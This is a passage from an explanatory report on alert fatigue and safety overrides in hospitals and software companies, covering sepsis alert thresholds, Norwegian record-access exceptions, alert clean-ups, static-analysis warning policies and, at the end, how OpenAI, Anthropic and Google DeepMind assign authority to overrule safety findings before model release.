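Call this extra cost *d*. It equals the drop in the response rate caused by one false alarm, multiplied by the number of later correct alerts affected and by the loss from ignoring one of them. The threshold becomes

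*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (*c* + *d* + *L*)

Murad and colleagues' study of depression alerts gives a very rough estimate of *d*. Doctors who had seen the most alerts in the past 90 days were 19 percentage points less likely to respond than those who had seen the fewest. The two groups differed by about 600 alerts, so each alert corresponds to a drop of about 0.03 percentage points. If a doctor will receive 100 correct alerts over the next few months, one more false alarm leads to about 0.03 additional missed cases. With *L* = 19, *d* is 0.57, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

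The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the alerts may not have caused the whole difference and the count included both correct and false alerts. Much of *d* may also fall on other teams' alerts, so the team that sets the sepsis cut-off may never hear about it.

Alert fatigue can cause staff to treat fewer sepsis patients when an alert is more sensitive. Suppose a low cut-off flags 80 of every 100 sepsis cases, but staff act on only half of the alerts, so they treat 40 patients because of an alert. If a higher cut-off flags 60 cases and staff act on 80% of the alerts, they treat 48. Validation studies usually report the share of cases flagged, 80% and 60% here, because a silent test, in which staff don't see the alerts, can't measure how they would respond.

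Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute in their four-system study, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Muting can also hide a correct warning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's model silently on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, without tuning it to local patients. They judged the scores hour by hour, counting one as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours. With an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. This is probably because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which then muted the software as sepsis approached.

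In the same study, the apparent alert burden depended heavily on the unit of counting. With one result per patient, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alarms for every true one. Counted hour by hour, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences, only 4% were correct, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

The same cut-off can also produce different results for different groups of patients. At the cut-off of 25 that Tuttle and colleagues used, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest patients and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. A doctor who treats mostly older people would therefore see far more false alarms than the hospital average.

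### How often other hospital alerts are right

Sepsis alerts are not unusually inaccurate by hospital standards. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, reviewed 17 studies of alerts that appear when doctors order drugs. They put most positive predictive values between 20% and 40%, but individual results ran from 0% for some types of alert to 97% for others. (Their abstract gives a narrower range, 8% to 83%.)

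Some of this spread comes from different definitions of a correct alert. In one study, reviewers counted an alert as correct if it agreed with a standard drug reference. In another, reviewers counted it as correct if someone then advised a change or stepped in to prevent harm. An alert can easily meet the first definition but not the second, so a hospital shouldn't rank its alerts using figures from studies with different definitions.

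The trigger also affects the share of alerts that are correct. One study in the review tested alerts for drugs that lower a patient's platelets, the cells that help blood clot. When any platelet count below a fixed limit set off the alert, 73 of 204 alerts were correct (36%). Requiring the count to fall by at least half between two tests raised the share to 83% (10 of 12). However, this stricter trigger produced far fewer correct alerts, and 12 alerts are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely.

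Carli and colleagues suspected that inaccurate alerts could slow doctors down. They cite a study in which doctors with an alert took 1.6 days longer to stop a harmful drug than doctors without one. That result was barely statistically significant, and fatigue is one of several possible explanations.

Hospitals can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more cases by giving the software better information. At an 800-bed hospital, basic checks for interacting and duplicate drugs produced 2,607 alerts, of which 150 (5.8%) were correct. A more advanced system that also used details such as lab results, diagnoses and age produced 2,256 alerts, of which about 380 (17%) were correct.

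## Emergency overrides that became routine: drug cabinets and patient records

The patients in the Philadelphia trial went without drugs because their doctors had to ask for permission. With some other controls, hospitals let staff go ahead at once and check afterwards whether they had a good reason. This avoids the delay, but the review is only possible if staff rarely use the override. In Norway, hospital staff used one such override to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

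### Two ways past the rules

Most safety-critical software, such as railway signal controls, refuses access in unclear cases. Hystad's (2014) Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, explains that hospitals have to grant it, because a doctor who can't see a patient's history may give the wrong treatment. Norwegian hospitals therefore have two ways around the normal access rules.

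Self-authorised access is for legitimate work that the rules don't cover. The user gives a reason, usually from a list, and the record opens. Emergency access is for threats to a patient's life or health, and it usually takes more effort. The user may have to enter a password again, repeat the request for each part of the record, and finish within a time limit. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, which accompanies the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct, tells hospitals to document the reason for each emergency access and follow it up as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that someone has to look into.

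*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analyzed the logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures people usually quote from that study: 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 records by authorising themselves. Hystad cites counts from Rostad's later doctoral thesis, which cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway.

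| | Self-authorised access | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ordinary work that the rules don't cover | Threats to life or health |
| Uses in one month | 54,096 | 67 |
| Average per day | About 1,800 | About 2 |

The two accounts probably describe the same data. Hystad reports the 54,096 uses as 17% of all record openings and the 67 uses as 0.07%, but these percentages can't be shares of the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 openings and the second about 96,000. The numbers make sense if 54,096 and 67 are counts of patients' records, because they would then be about 54% and 0.07% of the 100,000 records that Yeng and colleagues mention. The 17% would be a separate figure for the share of openings.

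On either reading, staff used the general exception about 800 times as often as the emergency one. They could often see the same information more easily by authorising themselves, so they had little need for the stricter route. The difference therefore doesn't show that the extra steps kept emergency access rare.

Norway's national auditor found a similar situation in 2014, when it tested access to records at the largest hospital trust in each of the country's four health regions. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that two of the four trusts didn't use emergency access. One of those two, St. Olavs in Trondheim, let staff in a very wide range of jobs authorise their own access, including nurses who could open psychiatric records from a medical ward. Some staff at St. Olavs and in Oslo didn't know they had such access.

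### Why ordinary work needed an exception

Most record systems give access by job and department, so a nurse on the heart ward can open the records of patients there. But patients move around, and their diagnoses change. A lung specialist may need to advise on a heart patient, or a doctor may get a test result after the patient has gone home. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, argues that such work is too unpredictable for strict rules and that access should follow the patient's course of treatment instead.

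Most of the reasons listed on the override screen describe ordinary work. Hystad reproduces the standard list from DIPS, one of the two main record systems in Norwegian hospitals. Its 15 entries include finishing paperwork, answering a call from the patient's family, advising another department, teaching and research. Only one, for opening a locked record, refers to an emergency. The designers of DIPS evidently expected these tasks, yet staff still had to use the override each time.

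Strict rules also hinder care. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 26.5% said a lack of access had prevented them from doing some of their work. A hospital that removed the exception without changing the rules would make this problem worse.

Staff who need an exception every day may stop thinking about it. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, self-authorised access accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of the people who used it most did not consciously choose which reason to give. When interviewers asked 17 heavy users about the procedure, about half called it irritating and the rest said you got used to it.

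### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has checked it

An automated dispensing cabinet is a locked, computerized store of drugs on a hospital ward. Normally a pharmacist checks the doctor's order before a nurse can take the drug. An override lets the nurse take the drug without this check when the patient can't wait.

*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets, 23 of them from the United States. One 2023 article warns that nurses frequently use the override when there is no emergency, which contributes to medication errors. It recommends that nurses join the committees responsible for cabinet safety. A 2019 review of cabinets in emergency care notes that staff can come to rely too much on the technology.

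Speed is part of the cabinets' appeal. At a British mental health hospital in the review, nurses took an average of 2.37 minutes to give a dose after the cabinet arrived, down from 2.94, which saved about an hour of nursing time per ward each day. Waiting for a pharmacist can use up the time saved, so a busy nurse has a reason to override even when nothing is urgent.

Poor planning can add to the pressure. A Canadian hospital introduced its cabinets during a staff shortage. Researchers there found problems with refrigerated drugs, stock control and the reporting of discrepancies, and thought the planners had paid too little attention to how nurses already worked. Better stock control or faster order checks might therefore reduce overrides more than telling nurses to override less. This is an inference from how the work is organized, and counting overrides before and after such a change would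 provide much stronger evidence.

The best-known death after a cabinet override happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017. A nurse who was supposed to give a patient the sedative midazolam used the override and mistakenly took vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The vial carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge imposed three years' probation.

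Prosecutors argued that the nurse had ignored obvious warnings. The nurse admitted the mistake but said staff at the hospital used overrides every day. Nursing organizations objected that prosecuting people for errors would discourage others from reporting theirs.

A nurse who sees the same override screen many times a day has little reason to read it, much as doctors dismiss repeated drug alerts. Habit is a weaker explanation for missing the warning on the vial, since most drugs don't carry one like it. Hospitals can also reduce the damage from such a mistake by limiting which drugs the override releases. For example, a ward where nobody needs a paralyzing drug urgently can leave it off the override list.

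### Reasons that nobody can check

Riksrevisjonen found that the four Norwegian trusts barely had the safeguard hospitals usually cite to defend broad overrides, which is that staff must log a reason and someone can look into it later. The record systems accepted any word or character as a reason, and staff complained that the menu options did not match their work. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried them out systematically on its own initiative. They did few checks, mostly at patients' request. Riksrevisjonen concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping was almost a matter of chance.

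The number of lookups makes this hard to fix. In October 2010, staff at Rikshospitalet looked up records more than a million times. If about 15% of those lookups were self-authorised, checking one month's worth at three minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or about 50 people working full time. At the eight hospitals in central Norway, one person could check the 67 emergency accesses at that pace in less than half a day, and even spending an hour on each would be manageable.

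The University of Michigan's health system logged over four million record accesses in a week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). The paper proposes that software look for an innocent explanation for each access, so that reviewers need to examine only those without one. For example, a doctor who had an appointment with the patient that day had an obvious reason to open the record.

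Oslo University Hospital tried a different method, using software to score lookups by how far they departed from normal patterns. Hystad reports that the software analyzed about 7.3 million lookups and gave 150 an especially high score. Managers followed up 29 of these. People can handle that workload, but the figures don't measure how many improper lookups the software missed.

Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of access logs for a hospital with 53 employees and trained several kinds of software to find intruders using stolen passwords. Several methods caught more than four fifths of the malicious activity with almost no false alarms. But the simulated intruders were easy to spot because they opened more records than real staff did and often ignored the usual workflow. A nurse who looks up one neighbor's record would be much harder to find. The software also had trouble telling normal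 work from unusual but legitimate access, such as a doctor helping with an emergency in another department. Even the method with the best overall balance was wrong about a third of the time when it flagged access as unusual.

### An email the same night

Prompt follow-up can have a large effect once a hospital knows who broke the rules. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees at a large American academic medical center. Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system caught each of them opening the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to look up. That night, 219 of them, chosen at random, received an email telling them that the system had identified them, that they had no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorized access violated the patient's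 privacy. The other 225 received nothing.

| | Email the same night | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

Almost all of the repeat violations in the group without an email (313 of 326) involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. Many of these employees were apparently following one person's case, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's. The email got nearly everyone who received it to stop. The medical center disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the effect came from the warning itself or from fear of later discipline.

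The trial report has some flaws. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but say they chose the recipients at random, and they don't explain how. Their description of the statistics mentions Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, a passage that presumably comes from another paper. One of the three worked for Protenus, which sells software that monitors access to patient records. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be due to chance or the choice of statistical test.

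A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to emergency overrides. The medical center later confirmed that everyone in the trial had broken the rules, but most people who use an override probably have a good reason. Suppose 1% of the 54,096 self-authorised accesses in Norway were improper. If every access triggered an email, about 540 emails would be justified and more than 53,000 would accuse people who had only been doing their jobs, so staff would soon learn to ignore them.

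Logging may also make some staff afraid to open records they need, and logging alone does not stop all snooping. In the survey of 395 health workers, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading information they needed professionally. Yet 17.6% in the first survey and 13.6% in the second admitted reading records without a professional reason.

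A reviewer might avoid part of this problem by sending a neutral message that asks what the person needed the record for and whether the normal rules should have allowed it. Snoopers would still know that someone had noticed, and the replies would give the hospital information for improving its rules. Nobody in the email trial received such a message, so its effect is unknown.

### Fixing the normal route

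Rostad and Edsberg found most of the recorded reasons useless for catching misuse, but the informative ones gave them ideas for granting access without an exception. For example, if many people override a rule because they are advising another department, the hospital can give a specialist access as soon as someone requests the advice.

Norway's standard for record systems has taken this approach since 2001 by tying access to decisions about a patient's care. For example, a surgeon may decide that a patient should come back for a check-up in a year and note what information the next doctor will need. When another doctor carries out the check-up, the software opens the relevant parts of the record because the appointment is already there. The doctor doesn't have to claim an exception, and the log records the actual reason for the access.

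Staff still needed overrides after Sørlandet Hospital introduced the new system in 2012. DIPS could not accommodate the way some of them worked, and people complained that they had to use the exceptions too often. The hospital responded by giving staff broader normal access than it had planned. When Hystad surveyed users and administrators, they still described extensive use of exceptions and a lack of systematic follow-up.

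Broader access reduces overrides, but it can also remove the protection. Riksrevisjonen found that many staff could already open records they did not need. In parts of two trusts, normal access to the records of psychiatric or addiction patients had no time limit after discharge. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used self-authorised access, other employees could also open the record for 24 hours without giving a reason. A single entry in the override log could therefore represent many people with access.

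A hospital that wants fewer overrides also needs to track how many people can open a record without one. Overrides can fall because the software now recognizes a specialist's request for access, which improves the control, or because everyone in the building has access, which weakens it.

Another option is to limit what an override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that software infer the type of emergency and release only the records relevant to it. A doctor treating a severe allergic reaction might see allergies and current drugs but not psychiatric notes. This would make misuse less harmful, but the software could withhold something important if it inferred the wrong type of emergency.

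An AI company could face the same choice if engineers kept using an emergency route to release routine updates. It could build a faster check for those updates or exempt them from the gate. Either change would reduce overrides, but if the updates were exempt, nobody would be checking them.

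## Removing checks that nobody acts on: hospital alert reviews and code checks

Hospitals and software companies keep many checks that people override almost every time. Removing such a check saves time, but the check may be the only warning of a rare danger. In both settings, a few badly designed checks can cause a large share of the overrides, and staff can often fix those checks instead of removing them. Nobody knows how often removing a check has led to harm, because very few researchers have studied it.

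### Eleven alerts behind half of the overrides

In the first half of 2023, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts. Eleven of them produced nearly half of the overrides in its hospitals, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 74.9% of the time. These figures exclude alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

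The researchers found the eleven alerts by counting how often staff had dismissed each alert and plotting the daily numbers. Dismissals were steady for eight and had risen sharply for three. A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then discussed why the hospital needed each alert and why people overrode it. The panel finished reviewing the worst alerts in a single session. The table shows four of them.

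| Alert | Times shown in six months | Override rate | Times staff acted | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient may be suicidal | 141,431 | 98% | 2,711 | Responds to the wrong diagnoses |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 117,186 | 96% | 4,211 | Staff can't complete the record at that point |
| Allergies not verified | 101,397 | 98% | 2,231 | Can appear before the nurse or pharmacist has checked them |
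| Patient may need a dietitian | 99,339 | 86% | 13,554 | Exists to satisfy a regulation |

The suicide alert has a clear design fault. It prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment based on diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, not on the reason for the admission. A patient admitted with a broken hip could trigger it because of depression recorded years ago. Nurses also can't request the assessment from within the alert, so a nurse who agrees with it may have to dismiss it and make the request elsewhere, which could look like an override in the log.

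Another alert had no fault in its logic. It warns staff when a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It became much more frequent in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. Mayo had ended its universal masking rule for Covid-19 around that time. The alert's designers had built it for infection control staff, but a later version also interrupted nurses and doctors. Nurses at the site, many of them new, thought monitoring isolation was not their job.

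The researchers recommended showing the isolation alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them. They don't report how many overrides this prevented or whether patients benefited. Alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which caused about half of Mayo's interruptions, are harder to change.

### Why hospitals rarely retire an alert

The isolation alert worked as programmed, and some hospitals would count that as success. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Fifteen were clinicians, and the other seven helped approve, design or maintain alerts. The clinicians wanted alerts that changed how they treated a patient, but the hospital's information systems administration considered an alert successful if it worked as designed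 and gave accurate information, whether or not anyone accepted it.

An interviewee from the information systems team thought an alert was really good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. David Bates, the Brigham researcher who wrote the editorial on the Philadelphia trial, has a stricter rule of thumb. EHRIntelligence quotes him as saying an alert should change what the clinician does at least a third of the time, and ideally half.

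The Brigham team meets every month to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. It takes some back to the committees that approved them, which are often reluctant to give them up. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires at most two a month.

Khan and Schnipper's interviewees gave several reasons why alerts accumulate. Safety leaders worried more about a missing alert than an unnecessary one, and some did not trust clinicians to remember things unprompted. Alerts are also a cheap response to an accident or a new regulation. A study Khan and Schnipper cite put the cost of creating a drug alert at roughly $250 to $520. Hiring pharmacy technicians to help check patients' drug lists costs far more, so the hospital uses alerts to push doctors to check them. The hospital doesn't pay directly for the time clinicians spend dismissing alerts.

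Brigham tests new alerts silently, usually for a few weeks, before staff see them. But the information systems interviewee admitted that the hospital had neglected reviews after launch, such as checking after six months whether an alert was still worth having.

The study covers one hospital, and only three interviewees (the information systems member and two clinical leads) described the hospital's official idea of success. Clinicians with strong opinions may also be overrepresented, since only four of about 444 replied to the group emails and the other interviewees were invited personally. But the retirement figures don't depend much on opinion, and they suggest that a monthly meeting achieves little if the committee that requested an alert can also decide to keep it.

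### What happened after two clean-ups

Johns Hopkins Bayview, the Baltimore hospital, avoided this problem by removing all intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts at once. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that the share of drug orders with any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and that the acceptance rate for all alerts in the study rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

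The acceptance rate rose even though doctors and other staff canceled fewer orders in response to alerts, because the number of alerts fell faster than the number of cancellations. The hospital handled about 242,000 drug orders in the five months before the change and 246,000 in the five months after. The percentages imply that staff canceled roughly 3,300 orders in response to alerts before the change and 2,900 after it.

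Nobody knows whether the roughly 400 missing cancellations mattered. Some may have involved harmless combinations, and staff may have placed some of the canceled orders again. The researchers couldn't track repeat orders and didn't measure harm to patients. When the Boston hospitals hid their mildest alerts, acceptance of the others likewise rose only slightly.

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a competition to review its alerts one at a time, in two rounds of about three months. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes the program, called Clickbusters. Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of the alerts shown, and 9.1% of the interruptive ones.

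To rank groups of related alerts by how much they bothered people, the organizers added the number of times the alerts appeared to ten times the number of interruptive overrides. Volunteers, mostly clinicians with some training in the software, then chose alerts to investigate. They studied each alert's rules and history, looked at a sample of overrides and the comments people had left, and wrote to the staff who saw the alert most. They also checked whether the medical evidence still supported it. After discussing possible changes with the people responsible, they tested the new version and monitored it once it was live. Winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards.

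| | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 84 |
| Turned off | 10 |
| Modified | 42 |
| Left unchanged | 32 |
| Fewer alerts per week | 71,227 (about 15%) |

A single alert about managing chronic illness, which the reviewers considered unnecessary, accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227. A primary care doctor without the formal software training had picked it out. The other 83 reviews together removed about 30,000 alerts a week, or 6% of the original total. (A news article from VUMC (2022), the medical center itself, describes all 71,227 as interruptive, but Vanderbilt had only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week to begin with.)

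Some volunteers improved alerts by replacing or revising them instead of simply deleting them. One replaced an interruptive alert about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. Another made 26 changes to an alert about checking patients' drugs on admission.

Volunteers spent from two hours to more than 20 on the work, and the organizers spent about 120 hours preparing. The scoring may have encouraged volunteers to make changes, since analysis earned at most 4 of the 15 points and the rest were for designing, building and evaluating a new version. Even so, volunteers left more than a third of the alerts unchanged. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared, but not whether patients were better or worse off.

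Software may be able to do some of this work. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a later project at Vanderbilt that used records of staff responses to alerts to generate proposals for narrower rules. The proposals that experts approved could have eliminated 9.3% of alerts. Some proposals matched changes staff had already made by hand, which suggests that the method finds real faults.

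### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Software companies have a similar problem with static analysis, in which a program looks for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer saw it and took no positive action. This definition includes correct warnings that the developer didn't understand, and excludes incorrect ones that led someone to tidy up the code.

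Google adopted this measure after several failures. In 2006 it ran a bug finder over its code every night and put the results on a dashboard. Few engineers used the dashboard, because they had to leave their normal work to do so and couldn't easily tell new problems from old ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of the warnings) and fixed 640 (16%). Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

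The company now allows no effective false positives from checks that block the build, the step that turns code into a working program. Before switching on one of these checks, the team fixes every existing case of the problem across Google's code, so that developers don't get blocked by a mistake someone else made years ago. Other checks only add a comment during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the shared code. The company allows up to 10% of these comments to be effective false positives.

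Reviewers and authors can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment. If a tool's "Not useful" clicks go above 10%, Google disables the tool until its authors improve it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. These clicks are an imperfect measure because they don't count developers who silently ignore a comment. Sadowski and colleagues say they chose the 10% "somewhat arbitrarily," though they think it suits developers well.

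A check can be correct even when developers complain about it. About once a week, someone reported a bug in a check that counted the values passed to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, because the developers were using formatting codes that the function didn't support. The complaints stopped once the team rewrote the warning to explain this. If the team had deleted the check instead, developers would have lost a correct warning.

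Google's limit may not suit hospitals, where it would switch off almost every alert described so far. The rule for sepsis alerts weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases. By that rule, if 90% of a check's warnings are correct, removing it makes sense only if a false alarm does more than nine times as much harm as a missed problem. That is plausible for untidy code, where tests or colleagues may catch the mistake later and false alarms make developers distrust the other checks. It is much less plausible for a drug that could kill someone or an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

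Google's definition also assumes that the person who ignores a warning is usually right. In the Boston primary care practices, reviewers judged about a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate. Under Google's definition, the warnings overridden in those cases would all have counted as false.

### The same bug finder at a better moment

When people ignore a warning, the cause may be its timing. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a program that looks for serious bugs such as those that crash an app. At first, Infer ran overnight on the whole Android app. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 bugs to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody did, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

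The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The analysis and false positive rate stayed the same, but developers fixed more than 70% of the bugs Infer reported.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A bug report from last night's list interrupts their current work, and they have to remember how a different piece of code works, whereas during code review they already have the relevant code in mind. A review comment also usually reaches the person who caused the problem, while a bug on the list may have been introduced by someone who has left the company.

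The comparison probably overstates the effect of timing. The overnight list covered old code already in use, while the review comments normally covered only problems introduced by the new change. Developers may reasonably care less about a bug that has been in the app for years without causing complaints. The first figure also comes from a few dozen bugs at most. But a rise from near zero to over 70% is so large that some of it almost certainly comes from showing the warning earlier and to the right person.

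Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where an important warning about code already on its way to users could get lost among trivial ones. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends sorting monitoring output by how soon someone must act. An urgent problem pages a person, a less urgent one becomes a task for the next few days, and everything else goes into a log that nobody has to read. It advises against emailing alerts in the hope that someone will notice the important ones, because people eventually stop reading the emails.

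A safety-eval dashboard could fail in the same way as Google's bug dashboard if people can release a model without ever opening it.

### Deciding in advance when releases stop

Google also has a way to stop releases without arguing over each one. A team sets a reliability target for its service, and the failures that the target allows are its "error budget." Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives the example of an imaginary game service. If the target is 99.9% successful requests, the budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures for a service that receives a million requests in four weeks.

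While the service stays within its budget, the team can release updates as usual. If the service exceeds its budget over the previous four weeks, the team must halt all changes except security fixes and repairs for top-priority problems until the service meets its target again. The freeze applies whatever caused the failures, but the cause determines what the team works on in the meantime. The team must work on reliability if its own code caused the failures, but can keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network fault. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the calculation or the required response.

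According to Google's guidance, error budgets remove a source of conflict between the engineers who keep a service running and the developers who want to launch new features. Both groups agree on the limit before anyone knows whose launch it will delay. An engineer who wants to stop a launch can then point to the limit instead of having to persuade the developers that the risk is too high.

Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and cause a series of broken releases once it ends. A freeze can also come too late. In one Google Cloud scenario, a service runs out of budget on day 20, but by day 16 the developers have tried several fixes without success, and so many daily updates have gone out that returning to an older version is impractical.

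These documents explain how the policy should work but contain no data on how often managers have ignored a freeze. An error budget also counts failures after they have reached users. That suits a game where 1,000 failed requests are acceptable, but it can't protect against a harm that would be unacceptable even once. For that kind of harm, an AI company could still agree on the stopping rule early, but it would have to base the rule on tests before release.

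### Could the removed check be the one that matters?

The main objection to removing ignored checks is that people sometimes act on them. Staff overrode Mayo's suicide alert 98% of the time, but they still acted on it 2,711 times in six months. Whether the alert is worth keeping depends on in how many of those cases the patient would otherwise have gone without help, which the study doesn't cover.

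Some dismissed alerts concern real dangers. Poly and colleagues describe a study in which definite or possible drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 alerts that doctors had inappropriately overridden, compared with 2.74 of every 100 that they had appropriately overridden. This is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it is weak support for keeping the alerts as they were, because doctors had dismissed them and the alerts had not prevented the harm.

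There is very little direct evidence on whether removing checks leads to harm. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, studied a medical center that lowered the severity of 99 of its 201 most frequent interaction alerts. They found no significant change in reported medication errors related to important interactions. However, they followed up for only one month, and hospital staff don't report every error, so the study could easily have missed a rare but serious harm.

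Removing alerts by category can leave patients at risk unidentified. The Baltimore researchers cite a study of warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Limiting the alerts to the drugs best known for this would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk, and the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate. Hospitals also worry about lawsuits if they turn off an alert and a patient is later harmed, though the Baltimore researchers knew of no such case.

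Doctors' complaints are useful for finding alerts that might be removed, but someone still has to judge the danger of removing them. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that asked its doctors which of 35 types of alert bothered them most. It then removed two types that it considered safe to lose, but not the most disliked one. That alert appears when it is too late in the day for a pharmacist to check the prescription, which is a good reason for doctors to take more care.

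A company can also keep a noisy check and filter its results. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on 433 warnings about advertising software at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Only 105 were correct. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each warning, so the 328 false ones would have taken 55 to 109 hours. The best methods, which combined language models with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings while keeping most of the real ones.

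Filtering reduces the risk of losing an important warning but doesn't eliminate it. A filter that kept 95% of the real bugs in the Tencent sample would still have hidden about five of them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that AI coding agents can remove most false warnings from security tools but may also hide real vulnerabilities. It adds that data leakage, in which software receives information about the test cases in advance, had inflated some earlier filters' test scores.

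To find out what a removed check would have caught, someone has to keep looking for the problems it used to flag. Facebook does this for its code checks by recording "missed bugs," which it learns about from crashes, security reviews and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. It also accepts more false alarms from checks for security and privacy problems, where a missed bug can do more damage. A hospital could similarly let a retired alert run silently for a few months, then have pharmacists review a sample of the patients who triggered it. If any of those patients had needed the warning, the hospital could turn the alert back on.

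## Who may overrule a safety finding at an AI company: the written rules

OpenAI's chief executive can launch a model even if the company's safety advisers recommend against it. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that power with an officer who runs the safety policy. Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who decide. Leaders at all three companies can also change the rules, which may make an override unnecessary.

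In hospital terms, these gates are hard stops for most employees, who can't release a model without approval from above, but OpenAI's gate is a soft stop for its chief executive, who can go ahead alone.

### The three frameworks side by side

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was already revising its framework when it applied the April 2025 version to Astra.

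In Anthropic's column, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Who sets the thresholds | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the scaling officer, after consulting the trust | Not named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |
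| Who judges the results | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts draft a Risk Report; the chief executive and the scaling officer review it | Not named; internal and external experts help as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the scaling officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse leadership | Nobody named for ordinary decisions; the board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Not stated |
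| What the company must record | Reports to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning | The risks, the protections, the reasons for going ahead, and departures from earlier practice | An assessment of the remaining risk, with a fuller safety case at the highest levels |
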